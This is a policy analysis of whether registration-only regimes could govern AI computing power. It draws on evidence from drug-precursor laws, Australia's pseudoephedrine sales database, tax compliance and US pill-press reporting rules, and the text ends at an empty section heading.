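# Can registration alone make the governance of AI computing power work? Evidence from precursor chemicals, pill presses and hazardous facilities

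## What a registration-only regime is and how it is supposed to work

A registration-only regime legally requires people to tell the state that they own, sell or run something dangerous, but they need no permission to do so and face no routine inspection afterwards. American law has used such duties, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside stricter rules, for chemicals that go into illegal drugs, machines that press powder into tablets, and sites that store hazardous materials. Lawmakers have recently taken the same approach to artificial intelligence, with duties to report large AI models and the computing equipment behind them. Registration is a small burden on honest people, and legislators can write the rules quickly. It is much less clear how often registration leads authorities to people who are breaking the law, and this depends largely on things other than the registration form itself.

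McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, give a plain example of registration. A plant that handles food for American consumers must send the US Food and Drug Administration its name, address, contact details and the categories of food it handles. The agency does not first judge whether the plant is fit to operate. (It does inspect food plants under other powers, so the American food system as a whole is not registration-only, though the filing duty taken by itself is.)

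Under licensing, by contrast, nobody may begin until an authority approves. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, calls this a "go or don't go" process in its principles on licensing and permitting. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States, for example, needs a construction permit and then an operating licence, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes in arguing for similar approval of AI models. Inspection can accompany either system. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, and inspectors then confirm what the laboratories disclosed, while officials run background checks on key staff.

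The name "registration" is an unreliable guide to how a regime works. The International Atomic Energy Agency's draft *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2024), for example, counts registration as a form of written permission. A better test is what a person may do after filing but before getting a reply, and whether anyone will come to inspect.

Governments that choose not to ban a dangerous item usually do so because it is dual-use, meaning that it has both lawful and harmful uses, and a ban would block the lawful ones too. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and also a precursor, a chemical that has lawful uses but can be made into an illegal drug or explosive (in this case methamphetamine). A pill press, which US law calls a tableting machine, can make vitamins as easily as counterfeit painkillers. AI chips raise the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker,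 Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that American export controls on more than a dozen countries restrict benign uses along with the military ones they target.

Licensing allows lawful use to continue but burdens every lawful user. The OECD warns that governments use licences too readily, and that overuse keeps firms out of markets, slows investment and stifles innovation. It also observes that governments sometimes license an activity only because they need information about it. In those cases a register will supply the information without requiring prior permission, which is the best general argument for registration.

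### From a filing to enforcement

For a registration-only regime to stop a counterfeiter who buys a pill press, several things have to happen. The counterfeiter has to file a declaration, meaning whatever a person or state files about its own equipment, sales or sites. The declaration has to be accurate enough to reveal something useful. If it places the press at the address of a vitamin company that does not exist, it is useless until somebody checks the address. Somebody therefore has to compare the declaration with information that the filer does not control, such as a shipping record. That comparison, together with the search for undeclared equipment, is called verification. An authority then has to act on what the comparison finds. Finally, the counterfeiter, or the next one, must not respond by switching to another supplier, place or method, which is known as displacement.

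All of this except the last step fits into one line:

P = r × [c·a + (1 − c)·u]

P is the chance that an authority acts against a given violator. The chance that the violator files is c, and a is the chance that the filing exposes the violation. For a non-filer, someone who had a duty to file and did not, u is the chance that the violation comes to light by other means. The chance that the authority acts once it knows of a violation, whether through the register or by other means, is r.

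The following numbers are invented for illustration. If one violator in ten files (c = 0.1), a filing exposes the violation one time in five (a = 0.2), other means find one non-filer in a hundred (u = 0.01), and the authority acts on half of what it learns (r = 0.5), then P = 0.5 × (0.02 + 0.009) = 0.0145, or about 1.5%. If the authority then obtains the sellers' shipping records and can find half of the non-filers (u = 0.5), P rises to 0.5 × (0.02 + 0.45) = 0.235, or 23.5%, with no change to the register. If the authority instead worked on the filings until every violator's filing exposed the violation (a = 1, with u still at 0.01), P would reach only about 5.5%, because nine violators in ten never file.

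The 23.5% is too high because it holds c fixed. A violator who knows the odds will presumably choose the safer option. When u is smaller than a, that means not filing. When u is larger than a, it means filing something bland and hoping nobody checks it. With u = 0.5 and a = 0.2, a violator who files runs a 10% risk, against 25% for one who doesn't. If all violators chose this way, P would fall to r times the smaller of a and u. Real violators are often careless or ignorant of the odds, so c will not shift this neatly. Still, the calculation shows why checking filings and searching for non-filers have to go together, since neither achieves much without the other.

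The formula does not account for displacement. If half of the violators move beyond the regime's reach, the 23.5% applies only to the half who stay, and an agency that counts only its own cases will not notice that the others have left.

### High coverage, wrong people

Coverage is the share of those required to file who do so. An agency can have high coverage and know almost nothing about violators. In another invented example, there are 1,000 owners of pill presses, of whom 20 make counterfeits. If 970 of the 980 lawful owners file and 2 of the 20 counterfeiters do, overall coverage is 97.2%, but coverage among counterfeiters is 10%. The overall figure mostly reflects lawful owners because they far outnumber counterfeiters.

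Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, propose that developers register large AI models without, for now, taking on any other duties. They expect most of those who comply to mean no harm, so the rule would help to reveal evaders, who may deserve a closer look from law enforcement. The invented numbers partly support this. Of the 28 non-filers, 18 are counterfeiters, against 2 of the 972 filers, so failure to file is a strong sign of guilt. But the register lists only the 972 filers, and identifying the other 28 requires comparing it with a second list, compiled by people other than the owners.

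Income tax offers some evidence of how much a second list helps. A tax return is a declaration, and for many kinds of income an employer or bank separately reports the same payment to the government. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, compliance is consistently higher where such third parties report income, and higher again where they also withhold the tax. *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a Washington watchdog, puts net misreporting in 2014–2016 at only 1% for wages and other income subject to both reporting and withholding. That low rate is not the effect of a second list alone, because withholding collects the tax before the taxpayer has a chance to hide anything.

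Tax compliance also shows the difference between coverage and accuracy, meaning whether what people file is true. CRFB's *Primer* on the tax gap, the difference between what Americans owe and what they pay on time, attributes 9% of it to people who never file and 77% to people who file but understate what they owe. The rest comes from people who report what they owe but don't pay it all on time. This ratio is a poor guide to pill presses, because employers make most workers hard for the IRS to miss, while the buyer of an unrecorded machine may have no counterpart who reports anything. The tax estimates also rest largely on audits, which may miss what people hide best. In 2021 Charles Rettig, then the IRS commissioner, thought the true gap could be as large as $1 trillion a year.

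### What a register can do without catching anyone

A register can still be useful when P is low. It may deter crime, since people respond to the risk they perceive, and the owner of a declared machine has to consider that the police may trace it. Failure to file can also be an offence in itself, which prosecutors may find easier to prove than the underlying crime. It is unclear how long the deterrent effect would last once people learned that nobody reads the filings.

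Registers also supply evidence after harm has occurred. McKernon and colleagues explain that a company must name an agent to accept legal papers when it registers, so anyone it harms knows where to send a lawsuit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI. If investigators can attribute a harmful output to a particular model, they could work with the company that supplies the computing power to shut the system down and find out who deployed it. These measures don't require anyone to spot the danger beforehand, but they help little when the harm is irreversible.

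A register also gives officials a picture of the industry. Hadfield and colleagues complained in 2023 that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about the leading AI models. For this purpose, the 97.2% in the example above is the right figure, because lawful owners make up most of the industry and the 18 missing counterfeiters hardly matter. Much of the disagreement about registers probably comes from people judging the same coverage figure by different purposes.

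Advocates of AI registers also have a way to raise c. Hadfield, an author of both proposals, and her co-authors would forbid customers to use unregistered models. McKernon and colleagues would make this ban the main means of enforcement, ahead of fines on developers. Customers would then ask for proof of registration, which a developer selling to banks or phone makers could hardly do without. But a developer who needs no lawful customers could ignore the arrangement, and those are the developers an authority would most want to find.

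### Computing power as the thing to register

Several AI proposals would register equipment, or the work it does, as well as finished models. Compute is the computing work used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with speed, which is measured in operations per second. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of full speed. To work on one model, the chips need very fast connections between them, and a set of chips linked this way is called an AI training cluster.

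A compute threshold is a number of operations, or a cluster capacity, above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for training at 10^25 operations, and an American order that the government has since revoked set one at 10^26. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for a closer look without settling what their developers must do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that any threshold is a compromise, because it applies a fixed cutoff to risks that mostly vary continuously.

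Heim and Koessler think developers would find it fairly hard to evade a training-compute threshold, because less training compute generally means a less capable and so less dangerous model. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives more cause for concern, because a developer can train a smaller model and then use more compute each time it runs, which existing thresholds don't count. In a hypothetical example, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24. If that is even roughly right, the threshold encourages developers to switch to this method, which breaks no rule.

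Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good point of control for four reasons: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Large clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling, and needs an industrial building. They concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another plant, and that finding one does not reveal which models run there. Locating chips is also harder than learning who bought them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, while its catalogue of data centres accounted for only 15% of them. That catalogue covers only large and visible sites, so a wider search would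 find more.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are released or leaked. But most AI development takes place on chips that developers rent from cloud companies, so a truthful declaration by the owner can leave the important user unnamed. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss a second duty, under which cloud companies would check who their customers are and report very large computing jobs.

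On quantifiability, the paper claims that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is plausible for hardware, since officials can count chips and look up their specifications. Verifying the work done on that hardware is much less developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the European nor the American regime had an independent technical means of checking reported training compute or finding unreported runs. Outsiders can estimate training compute. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it put above 10^25 operations by about mid-2025, and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Where it had to infer compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so they could justify questioning a developer but could not prove that a filing near the threshold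 was false.

The fourth property, the concentrated supply chain, matters most for u. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced logic chips, only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. A regulator would therefore need to ask only a few companies for the second list. Sastry and colleagues sketch an international registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors could search for missing chips. A buyer who did not report a purchase would still appear in the seller's report. Koopmanschap and Barten think that reliable tracking of new chips would leave only the existing ones to find, but they expect that search to become intractable as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks.

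Sastry and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for governing a technology through its inputs. Under this treaty, which covers chemical weapons and their precursors, member states declare their chemical plants and international inspectors visit them. The American laws on drug precursors at first required filings with much less checking, and data are available from before and after those laws took effect.

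## Before-and-after studies of precursor chemical laws

The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, which took effect in the United States in 1989, required companies trading in drug precursors to keep records of their sales. Since then, several American states, Canada, Mexico, Australia and the Czech Republic have written their own precursor rules, some much stricter. Each rule took effect in a known month, so researchers have been able to compare drug prices, hospital admissions and arrests before and after.

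Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray (2025) gathered 26 before-and-after studies, published between 2003 and 2023, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* Twenty of them concern the United States, 23 concern methamphetamine, and none concerns fentanyl. The studies test 37 interventions: laws, later measures that tightened them, and two cases of authorities closing a supplier. Giommoni and colleagues judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective.

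An earlier systematic review, from 2011, had found that seven of 15 interventions, all in North America, were effective. It attributed the failures mostly to producers having other sources of precursors or to imported methamphetamine filling the gap. Giommoni and colleagues also found many cases in which suppliers switched to new sources or routes, and they give two more reasons for failure. First, some rules covered chemicals that traffickers weren't using. For instance, when an American rule of 2005 covered certain chemical mixtures, heroin producers were still buying the pure chemical, and heroin's price and purity did not change. Second, other rules restricted cold medicines in shops, which hampered small producers but not large ones, who did not buy from pharmacies.

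The tally of 14 against 23 is a poor measure of registration's effect, because a pharmacy logbook and a national ban each count as one intervention. A rule also counts as effective if it reduced the number of laboratories police found, even where the drug stayed as cheap and pure as before.

### How the studies work

Twenty-four of the 26 studies are interrupted time series. The researcher takes a monthly series, such as hospital admissions for methamphetamine, and fits a statistical model that allows for its trend, its seasons and the tendency of each month to resemble the one before. The model also contains a term for the law. In its simplest form:

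y(t) = ω·I(t) + N(t)

Here y(t) is the number of admissions in month t, I(t) is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards, N(t) is the course the series would have taken without the law, and ω is the size of the jump, which the researcher wants to estimate. In an invented example, admissions are 100 a month when a law takes effect and have been rising by two a month, so the model would predict 124 a year later without the law. If hospitals admit 80 people that month, the estimated effect is a fall of 44, or about 35%. Comparing the 80 with the starting level would give a fall of 20%.

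The calculation depends on N(t) continuing as before, so ω also includes the effect of anything else that happens at the same time. Researchers guard against this with a control series that the law should not have affected. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, reviewed twelve studies led by James K. Cunningham, who did much of the pioneering work in this field, and found that ten used a control series. Most of those ten used other drugs as the control. If methamphetamine admissions drop after a methamphetamine law while heroin and cocaine admissions don't, a general change in hospitals or policing is an unlikely cause.

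Comparing a drug with other drugs can't rule out the effects of an event that touches only that drug. In December 2006 the United States brought sodium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine, under its precursor rules. James Cunningham's team found that cocaine then doubled in price and lost 35% of its purity, and that the number of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with no matching change for heroin or marijuana. But that July Colombia had appointed Juan Manuel Santos as defence minister, and he shifted the country's anti-drug effort away from destroying crops and towards disrupting production and trafficking. Between 2006 and 2009 Colombian cocaine seizures rose by 60% and laboratory shutdowns by 26%. This shift would also have made cocaine scarcer without affecting marijuana.

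The timing is also odd. Giommoni points out that cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, yet the studies date the rules' effect on street prices to the month each rule began. James Cunningham's team attribute the quick effect to a lack of chemical stockpiles. Giommoni finds this plausible for methamphetamine, which has a short supply chain, but much less so for cocaine and heroin.

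Researchers also have some freedom to choose when the "after" period begins. Two of the twelve studies date Mexico's restrictions on pseudoephedrine to November 2005, when the country began to cut imports. A third also counts January 2005, when Mexico had only resolved to tighten its controls, and this earlier date coincides with a sharp shift in the data. Giommoni reports no evidence of manipulation, but would like future studies to register their methods in advance. Giommoni and colleagues rated seven of the wider set of 26 studies as having a high risk that outside events had influenced the results.

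### What the rules required

The table sorts the main interventions by their most demanding requirement. Many laws combined several.

| Main requirement | Examples | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Traders keep records and report, and officials can stop shipments or bar traders | US act of 1989; US rules of 1992, 1995 and 2006 on cocaine-related chemicals | Large changes in price or purity after the 1989 and 2006 rules; one of three measures moved after each of the others |
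| Pharmacies or distributors enter sales in a central database | Queensland, 2005; Mexico, February 2006 (with a cap on each sale) | Mixed in Queensland; no detectable effect on Mexican supply to the US |
| Shops limit quantities, check identity or keep a logbook | US acts of 2000 and 2006; Texas, Oregon and Mississippi, 2005 | No fall in supply after the federal acts or in Texas; 47% fewer laboratory seizures in Oregon and 63% fewer in Mississippi |
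| Dealers need a licence | Canada, 2003–2004 | Methamphetamine purity in the US rose after two phases and fell after another; hospital admissions in Canada rose |
| Buyers need a prescription | Oregon, 2006; Mexico, 2007; Mississippi, 2010 | Laboratory seizures halved in Mississippi; no effect in Oregon or Mexico |
| Government caps imports or bans the chemical | Mexico, 2005 and 2008 | Treatment admissions in Mexico fell by 12% and 15% |
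| Authorities close a supplier | California, 1995; Mexico, 2007 | Hospital or treatment admissions fell by about half |

Strictness alone does not predict success. Canada's licensing system did worse than American record-keeping, and Mexico's outright ban had less effect than the closure of one company a year earlier. Where in the supply chain a rule applied seems to have mattered more. By Giommoni and colleagues' count, both supplier closures and five of the ten interventions in wholesale trade were effective, compared with seven of the 25 in retail.

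Almost none of these rules relies on registration alone. Wholesale record-keeping came with powers over shipments, and shop logbooks came with purchase limits. Queensland's database comes closest, but pharmacists there could still refuse a sale. Giommoni and colleagues note that nearly all the studies treat a law as a single action, so nobody has measured how much of an effect comes from the records rather than the rest of the law.

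### The record-keeping act of 1989

The American act at first seems the most encouraging case for registration, since its core was a duty to keep records. Importers, exporters, manufacturers and distributors had to record their transactions in listed chemicals, open the records to inspection and report losses or questionable deals. These duties applied above threshold quantities. GAO's *Drug Control* (1991), an early review by the audit office of the US Congress, examined how the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) set those thresholds and identified the companies the act covered.

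But the act went well beyond record-keeping. A company had to notify the authorities at least 15 days before importing or exporting a large quantity, and officials could suspend the shipment or disqualify the customer. This was close to a licensing regime for cross-border trade, in which shipments could go ahead unless officials objected. The DEA could also take increasingly severe measures against companies that handled chemicals badly. *The governance of illicit synthetic drugs* (Cherney, O'Reilly and Grabosky, 2005), which draws on interviews with regulators and police in several countries, lists registration, inspections, warning letters, administrative and civil action, and prosecution. Cherney and colleagues think the system's main strength was that companies could see the agency was willing to escalate.

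After November 1989, the price of heroin rose by 93%, its purity fell by 40%, and the quantity that authorities seized fell by 27%. The price of cocaine rose by 36%, but its purity fell by only 4%. Methamphetamine purity fell by about 17 percentage points across the continental United States, and in California hospital admissions for the drug fell by 35% and arrests by 44%. Because changes in all three drugs followed the same act, a coincidence in any one market is less likely. But this also means the drugs cannot serve as controls for one another, and the heroin study had no control series at all.

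The heroin effects lasted two to five years and the cocaine effects one to two. Methamphetamine purity began to recover after three years, and within five years it had passed 80% of its earlier level. By then, according to *Chemical Control*, an account of the American legislation, traffickers had turned to ephedrine tablets sold over the counter, which the 1989 act had exempted. Congress removed the exemption in 1993. The registered companies may have filed truthful records throughout, since the law had not required them to record the tablets.

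### The supplier closures of 1995

In mid-1995 the American government cut off a major source of methamphetamine precursors by shutting down suppliers. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found that the price of methamphetamine in California then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to the drug fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. The study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

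Removing a dominant supplier is about as forceful as precursor control gets, but the price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months.

Giommoni and colleagues count this closure and the 1993 law that ended the tablet exemption as two separate effective interventions. But they date the law's effect to August 1995, within months of the closure, and the measured changes are nearly the same. James Cunningham's team found that after the law, purity fell by 68 percentage points, California hospital admissions by 48% and arrests by 51%. Dobkin and Nicosia found that after the closure, the same measures fell by 70 points, 50% and 50%. The two studies almost certainly measured the same collapse, so they confirm that it happened but can't show whether the law or the closure caused it. According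 to *Chemical Control*, the law took effect in April 1994, sixteen months before the date the studies use. Its detailed rules probably came later, which would explain the gap, but a closure in mid-1995 fits the timing without that assumption.

A second closure gives some support to the view that removing a supplier matters more than the paperwork required of it. In March 2007 Mexican authorities moved against a pharmaceutical company and seized more than $200 million in cash. Treatment admissions for methamphetamine then fell by 56% in Mexico, and voluntary admissions in Texas fell by 48%. Past-year use in the United States declined by 35% and in 2014 was still below its earlier level. Mexico already had a permit system, having restricted pseudoephedrine imports since 2005. Some of the government's criminal complaints against the company concerned falsified import permits. If the complaints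 were right, the company had submitted false information under that system.

How strongly these closures support registration depends on how investigators found the suppliers. If investigators identified them from the sales records required by the 1989 act, the closures would be the best result of any register in this literature. The register may have contributed nothing if the lead came from an informant. A before-and-after study starts from the date of the closure, so it cannot show how the suppliers were found.

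### Queensland's sales register

Queensland, Australia, came closest to testing a register by itself. In November 2005 it introduced Project STOP, an online database in which pharmacists enter each request for a medicine containing pseudoephedrine. Ferris, Devaney and colleagues (2016) describe the system in *Assessing the utility of Project STOP in reducing pseudoephedrine diversion*. The pharmacist types in the number on the customer's photo identification. If someone has used that number to buy a similar product too recently, the screen shows the person's purchases over the previous 100 days. The pharmacist can allow the sale, refuse it, or complete it but mark it as a "safety sale", which records a suspicion without a confrontation. Police set a threshold at which a buyer becomes a person of interest.

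The pharmacist files the record, so the design doesn't depend on violators to report themselves. A buyer can avoid being recorded only by using someone else's identification or going to a pharmacy outside the system. Thirteen of Queensland's 951 pharmacies used the database at its launch, more than 90% by June 2008, and eventually 95%.

The police threshold seems to have caught some of the people it was meant for, picking out 1,289 buyers over eight years. One buyer visited 132 different pharmacies during 2007, but in 2013 no frequent buyer visited more than 19. The number of people making 21 or more purchases in a year rose to 648 in 2010 and then fell to 461 in 2013. Ferris and colleagues think it plausible that fewer people were trying to buy the medicine for illegal use.

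Their second count of suspects, people with 21 or more purchases in a year, is 3,149. They read the gap between this and the 1,289 as a sign that some buyers timed their purchases to stay below the police threshold. That is quite likely, but the 3,149 is a sum of yearly totals, so anyone who made 21 or more purchases in three different years is counted three times. The gap is therefore smaller than it looks. Either way, finding suspects in a register depends on somebody choosing a good rule for searching it.

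There was no sign that fewer suspicious purchases led to fewer drug laboratories. The rate at which police detected laboratories had been falling by 1.13% a month since January 2004, almost two years before the database existed, and the statistical model showed no change of direction at its launch. From July 2008 to August 2009 the rate rose by 8.62% a month, almost tripling, and then levelled off. (Giommoni and colleagues' table labels these two figures as rates per 100,000 people, but they are monthly percentage changes.) The rise began just after the database reached 90% of pharmacies.

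Ferris and colleagues offer four explanations. Queensland was the only Australian jurisdiction with the system until 2008, so buyers may have brought medicine in from other states. Some producers may have moved to chemicals that the database did not cover. Police gave officers more training in 2008 and opened the database to local intelligence staff, so they may have found more of the existing laboratories. Controls on equipment may also have split medium-sized laboratories into a larger number of small ones.

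All four are compatible with the data, because the number of laboratories detected is the number that exist multiplied by the chance of finding each one. If the register helped police to search, it would raise the count, and if it made pseudoephedrine harder for laboratories to get, it would lower the count. A register that did both could leave the count unchanged. Arrest counts are ambiguous in the same way. Another study of Queensland police records, which Giommoni and colleagues include, found no significant change in production or possession offences but 88 more arrests for supply. The extra arrests might reflect better policing or more dealing.

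Western Australia made the same database compulsory in November 2010. According to *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, refused sales had been rising until then, stayed flat for six to eight months, and then fell. The plateau may reflect buyers who had relied on pharmacies outside the system and were now refused there. If so, it is rare evidence of the value of the last few per cent of coverage, though changes to other pharmacy rules in 2007 and 2010 may also have affected refusals.

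### Why the American acts of 2000 and 2006 failed

Two later American laws restricted retail sales of pseudoephedrine. The Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 2000 cut the amount a customer could buy at once from 24 grams to 9. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, in force from April 2006, set limits of 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month. From that October, it also required shops to keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check buyers' photo identification, and record each buyer's name and address in a logbook.

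Neither the act of 2000 nor the act of 2006 worked by the measures researchers used. After the first, they found no fall in treatment admissions, drug seizures or laboratory seizures, and one study found purer and cheaper methamphetamine than before. After the second, laboratory seizures in Oregon and Mississippi did not change, and another study linked the law to increases of about 3% in larceny, burglary and aggravated assault. Giommoni and colleagues attribute both failures to the acts' focus on small producers at a time when imports from Mexico were growing.

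The evidence against the 2006 act is weaker than it seems, at least on laboratories. Laboratory seizures had already fallen by 47% in Oregon and 63% in Mississippi after both states passed strict shop rules in 2005. The federal act added little to these rules, so a test in those two states could hardly have found much effect. Researchers who studied the state laws of 2004–2005 as a group found that the laws cut laboratory seizures by 36%. But they found no change in methamphetamine prices, arrests or consumption, which is harder to dismiss.

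### Where the activity went

Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, have the best explanation of how both could be true. Because states adopted their laws at different times between 2004 and 2006, they could compare states that had tightened their rules with states that had not yet done so. They estimate that the controls raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Without an alternative supply, buyers would have faced a steep price rise.

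Mexican methamphetamine was an alternative to the domestic supply. The imported share of the market rose from about 60% to between 75% and 85% in the areas nearest the south-western border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest away. Freylejer and Orr calculate that this substitution removed 62% to 83% of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have caused. If the laws would have added $100 to the price of a given quantity of the drug, buyers paid only $17 to $38 more. The estimate depends on a model of a market without substitution, which nobody can observe, but the rise in the import share is consistent with it.

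An American agency that judged the laws by laboratory seizures would have missed this displacement and reported a success, because most of the lost production had moved to a country where it did not count seizures. Giommoni and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the Czech Republic, which tightened its rules on medicines in 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, suggest that better-organised groups took over the trade and bought their precursors in neighbouring countries with looser rules.

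Traffickers also switch chemicals. *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control 1990s* describes them adopting substitutes during that decade as the DEA closed off one source after another. According to *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, traffickers relied increasingly on chemicals other than ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from 2014 to 2021. After some of those alternatives came under international control, producers in some countries seem to have returned to the two older precursors, and by 2024 these made up about two thirds of all methamphetamine precursors seized.

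Over the same ten years, the quantity of methamphetamine seized worldwide tripled, while the quantity of precursors intercepted fell by 85% and the number of laboratories dismantled fell by 94%. UNODC attributes this to larger production sites, relocation to countries with weaker controls, and changes in reporting, including a narrower definition of a laboratory. Seizures are a poor measure of production because they depend on police effort, but it is hard to believe that producers were short of chemicals while seizures of the drug tripled.

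Mexico has more recently tried again to monitor precursors. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from a University of Virginia project, found that these reforms and closer control of ports coincided with a visible decline in recorded precursor shipments. NSDPI warns that diversion, false labelling, new routes and corruption can hide the trade, so the decline could mean less trade or less honest records. A companion NSDPI paper, *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico*, examined shipments from January 2020 to April 2026 and found that some apparent transit hubs were only the places where companies had registered, so the chemicals may never have passed through them. A register of AI chips would have the same flaw if it recorded a buyer's head office instead of the building where the chips run.

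How far these findings apply to AI chips depends on how easily developers could replace the chips. Giommoni and colleagues think methamphetamine markets recover quickly because producers can switch chemicals and move their sites. Heroin and cocaine producers have fewer options, and disruptions to those markets lasted longer. Advanced AI chips have few makers, so in this respect they look more like the heroin and cocaine chemicals, unless developers learn to manage with less training compute.

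### Whether temporary gains are worth having

James Cunningham's team makes a serious case that the laws worked better than the tally of failures suggests. Their studies found large changes after several laws in drug purchase prices, hospital admissions and police arrests, which different agencies recorded for different purposes. The fall in cocaine use after the 2006 rule lasted through all eight years they followed. Giommoni adds that administrative trade rules achieved these gains without sending more people to prison. The controls may also have made the remaining drug use less dangerous. After Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine, less potent forms of methamphetamine became more common in the United States, and injecting became rarer after the American laws of the 1990s.

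The drug-policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins called one of the team's papers the "most significant drug policy paper of this century", and added that if it isn't, it must be wrong. Giommoni stops short of calling it wrong. The findings on American methamphetamine laws in the 1990s seem convincing to Giommoni, but those on cocaine, heroin, Canada and Mexico less so. Prices in other countries could help test the cocaine result. Most of the world's cocaine comes from the same few producers, so if the American rule caused a shortage, prices should have jumped in Europe too.

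Even an effect that fades has some value. If a law halves hospital admissions and the effect then wears off evenly over 18 months, it prevents as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. But the burden on people who buy cold medicine doesn't wear off. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, conclude that the controls were probably worthwhile at first, but that producers adapted in the long run while buyers could not. (This is Scott Cunningham, not the James Cunningham of the twelve studies.) People with colds still have to ask at the counter and show identification, as *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* describes, and at least a dozen states make pharmacies record every buyer's identity.

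Their argument applies most strongly to rules that burden millions of ordinary customers. A duty on a few hundred chemical distributors costs far less to maintain, so a much smaller lasting benefit would justify it. It can also remain useful long after the first shock has passed if officials keep using the records to find new suppliers who sell to traffickers.

The largest gap in this literature is whether and how officials enforced the laws. Giommoni and colleagues found no study that discusses enforcement in depth, so they could not say whether the laws with the biggest effects were also those that officials enforced hardest. The before-and-after studies measure changes in the market but leave every term on the right-hand side of P = r × [c·a + (1 − c)·u] unknown. If prices rose after a record-keeping law, officials may have used the records to stop shipments, or suppliers may have grown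 cautious because somebody might read the records. Telling these explanations apart would require case files that show who filed records, who checked them and what led to arrests.

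## Court and customs records on pill presses

Some of those case files are public for pill presses. A press is the closest precedent for an AI chip among the things people have had to report under American law, because it is a durable, often imported machine with lawful uses. The act that required chemical traders to keep records from 1989 also covered presses and encapsulating machines, which fill gelatin capsules.

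### One press, four reports

The law's reporting duties apply to a "regulated person", which for machines means anyone who makes, distributes, imports or exports one, or who brokers an international sale. Owning or using a press does not by itself make someone a regulated person.

Suppose a dealer in California imports a press from China and sells it to a vitamin company in Ohio. The DEA's March 2026 notice, *Notification of Reports for Regulated Machine Import/Export/Domestic Transfer*, sets out the dealer's duties. The dealer must file a report on DEA Form 452 at least 15 days before the press reaches the port, and file again within 30 days of receiving it to confirm the details. When the Ohio company buys the press, the dealer must report the sale orally to the local DEA office, then send a Form 452 within 15 days after shipping. The dealer must also establish who the buyer is, which for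 an individual or anyone paying cash means at least a signature, a driving licence and one other proof of identity. The dealer must keep a record of the sale for two years.

Nobody has to approve the sale to Ohio, and the DEA may receive the written report after the buyer has the press. The domestic half of the rule is about as close to registration alone as American law gets. The import half is somewhat stricter. The DEA gives each import report it accepts an identification number, and customs officers can seize a machine that arrives without the paperwork, so buyers and sellers tend to talk about the form as a kind of permission.

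The DEA has weaker inspection powers over pill press dealers than over companies that handle controlled drugs. A drug manufacturer or distributor needs a DEA registration, which is really a licence, since the agency can refuse or revoke it and can inspect the premises and stock. A dealer who sells only presses has no such registration for the agency to revoke, and the right to inspect covers mainly the records the dealer must keep.

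The duties apply to transactions, so they produce no lasting list of where the machines are. Once the Ohio company has its press, it can move the machine to another building without reporting it, and after two years the dealer may throw the record away. If the company later sells the press, it becomes a distributor and should file, though a small firm getting rid of one old machine may well not know that. Current law also doesn't require a press to carry a serial number, so police who seize one often can't tell which form, if any, describes it.

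In its 2023 *Supporting Statement for Regulated Transactions in Tableting/Encapsulating Machines*, filed to renew the form, the DEA expected 274 filers to send 25,101 forms a year, up from its 2020 estimate of 3,827. It attributed the increase to normal business activity. It budgeted for one full-time specialist and one half-time analyst to handle the forms, which allows about seven and a half minutes of staff time per form if they do nothing else. Agents in the field offices also receive reports and may follow up on some of them, so the total attention is probably greater. The DEA does not publish the results, so there is no way to tell how much this work achieved.

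### eBay and the question of who must file

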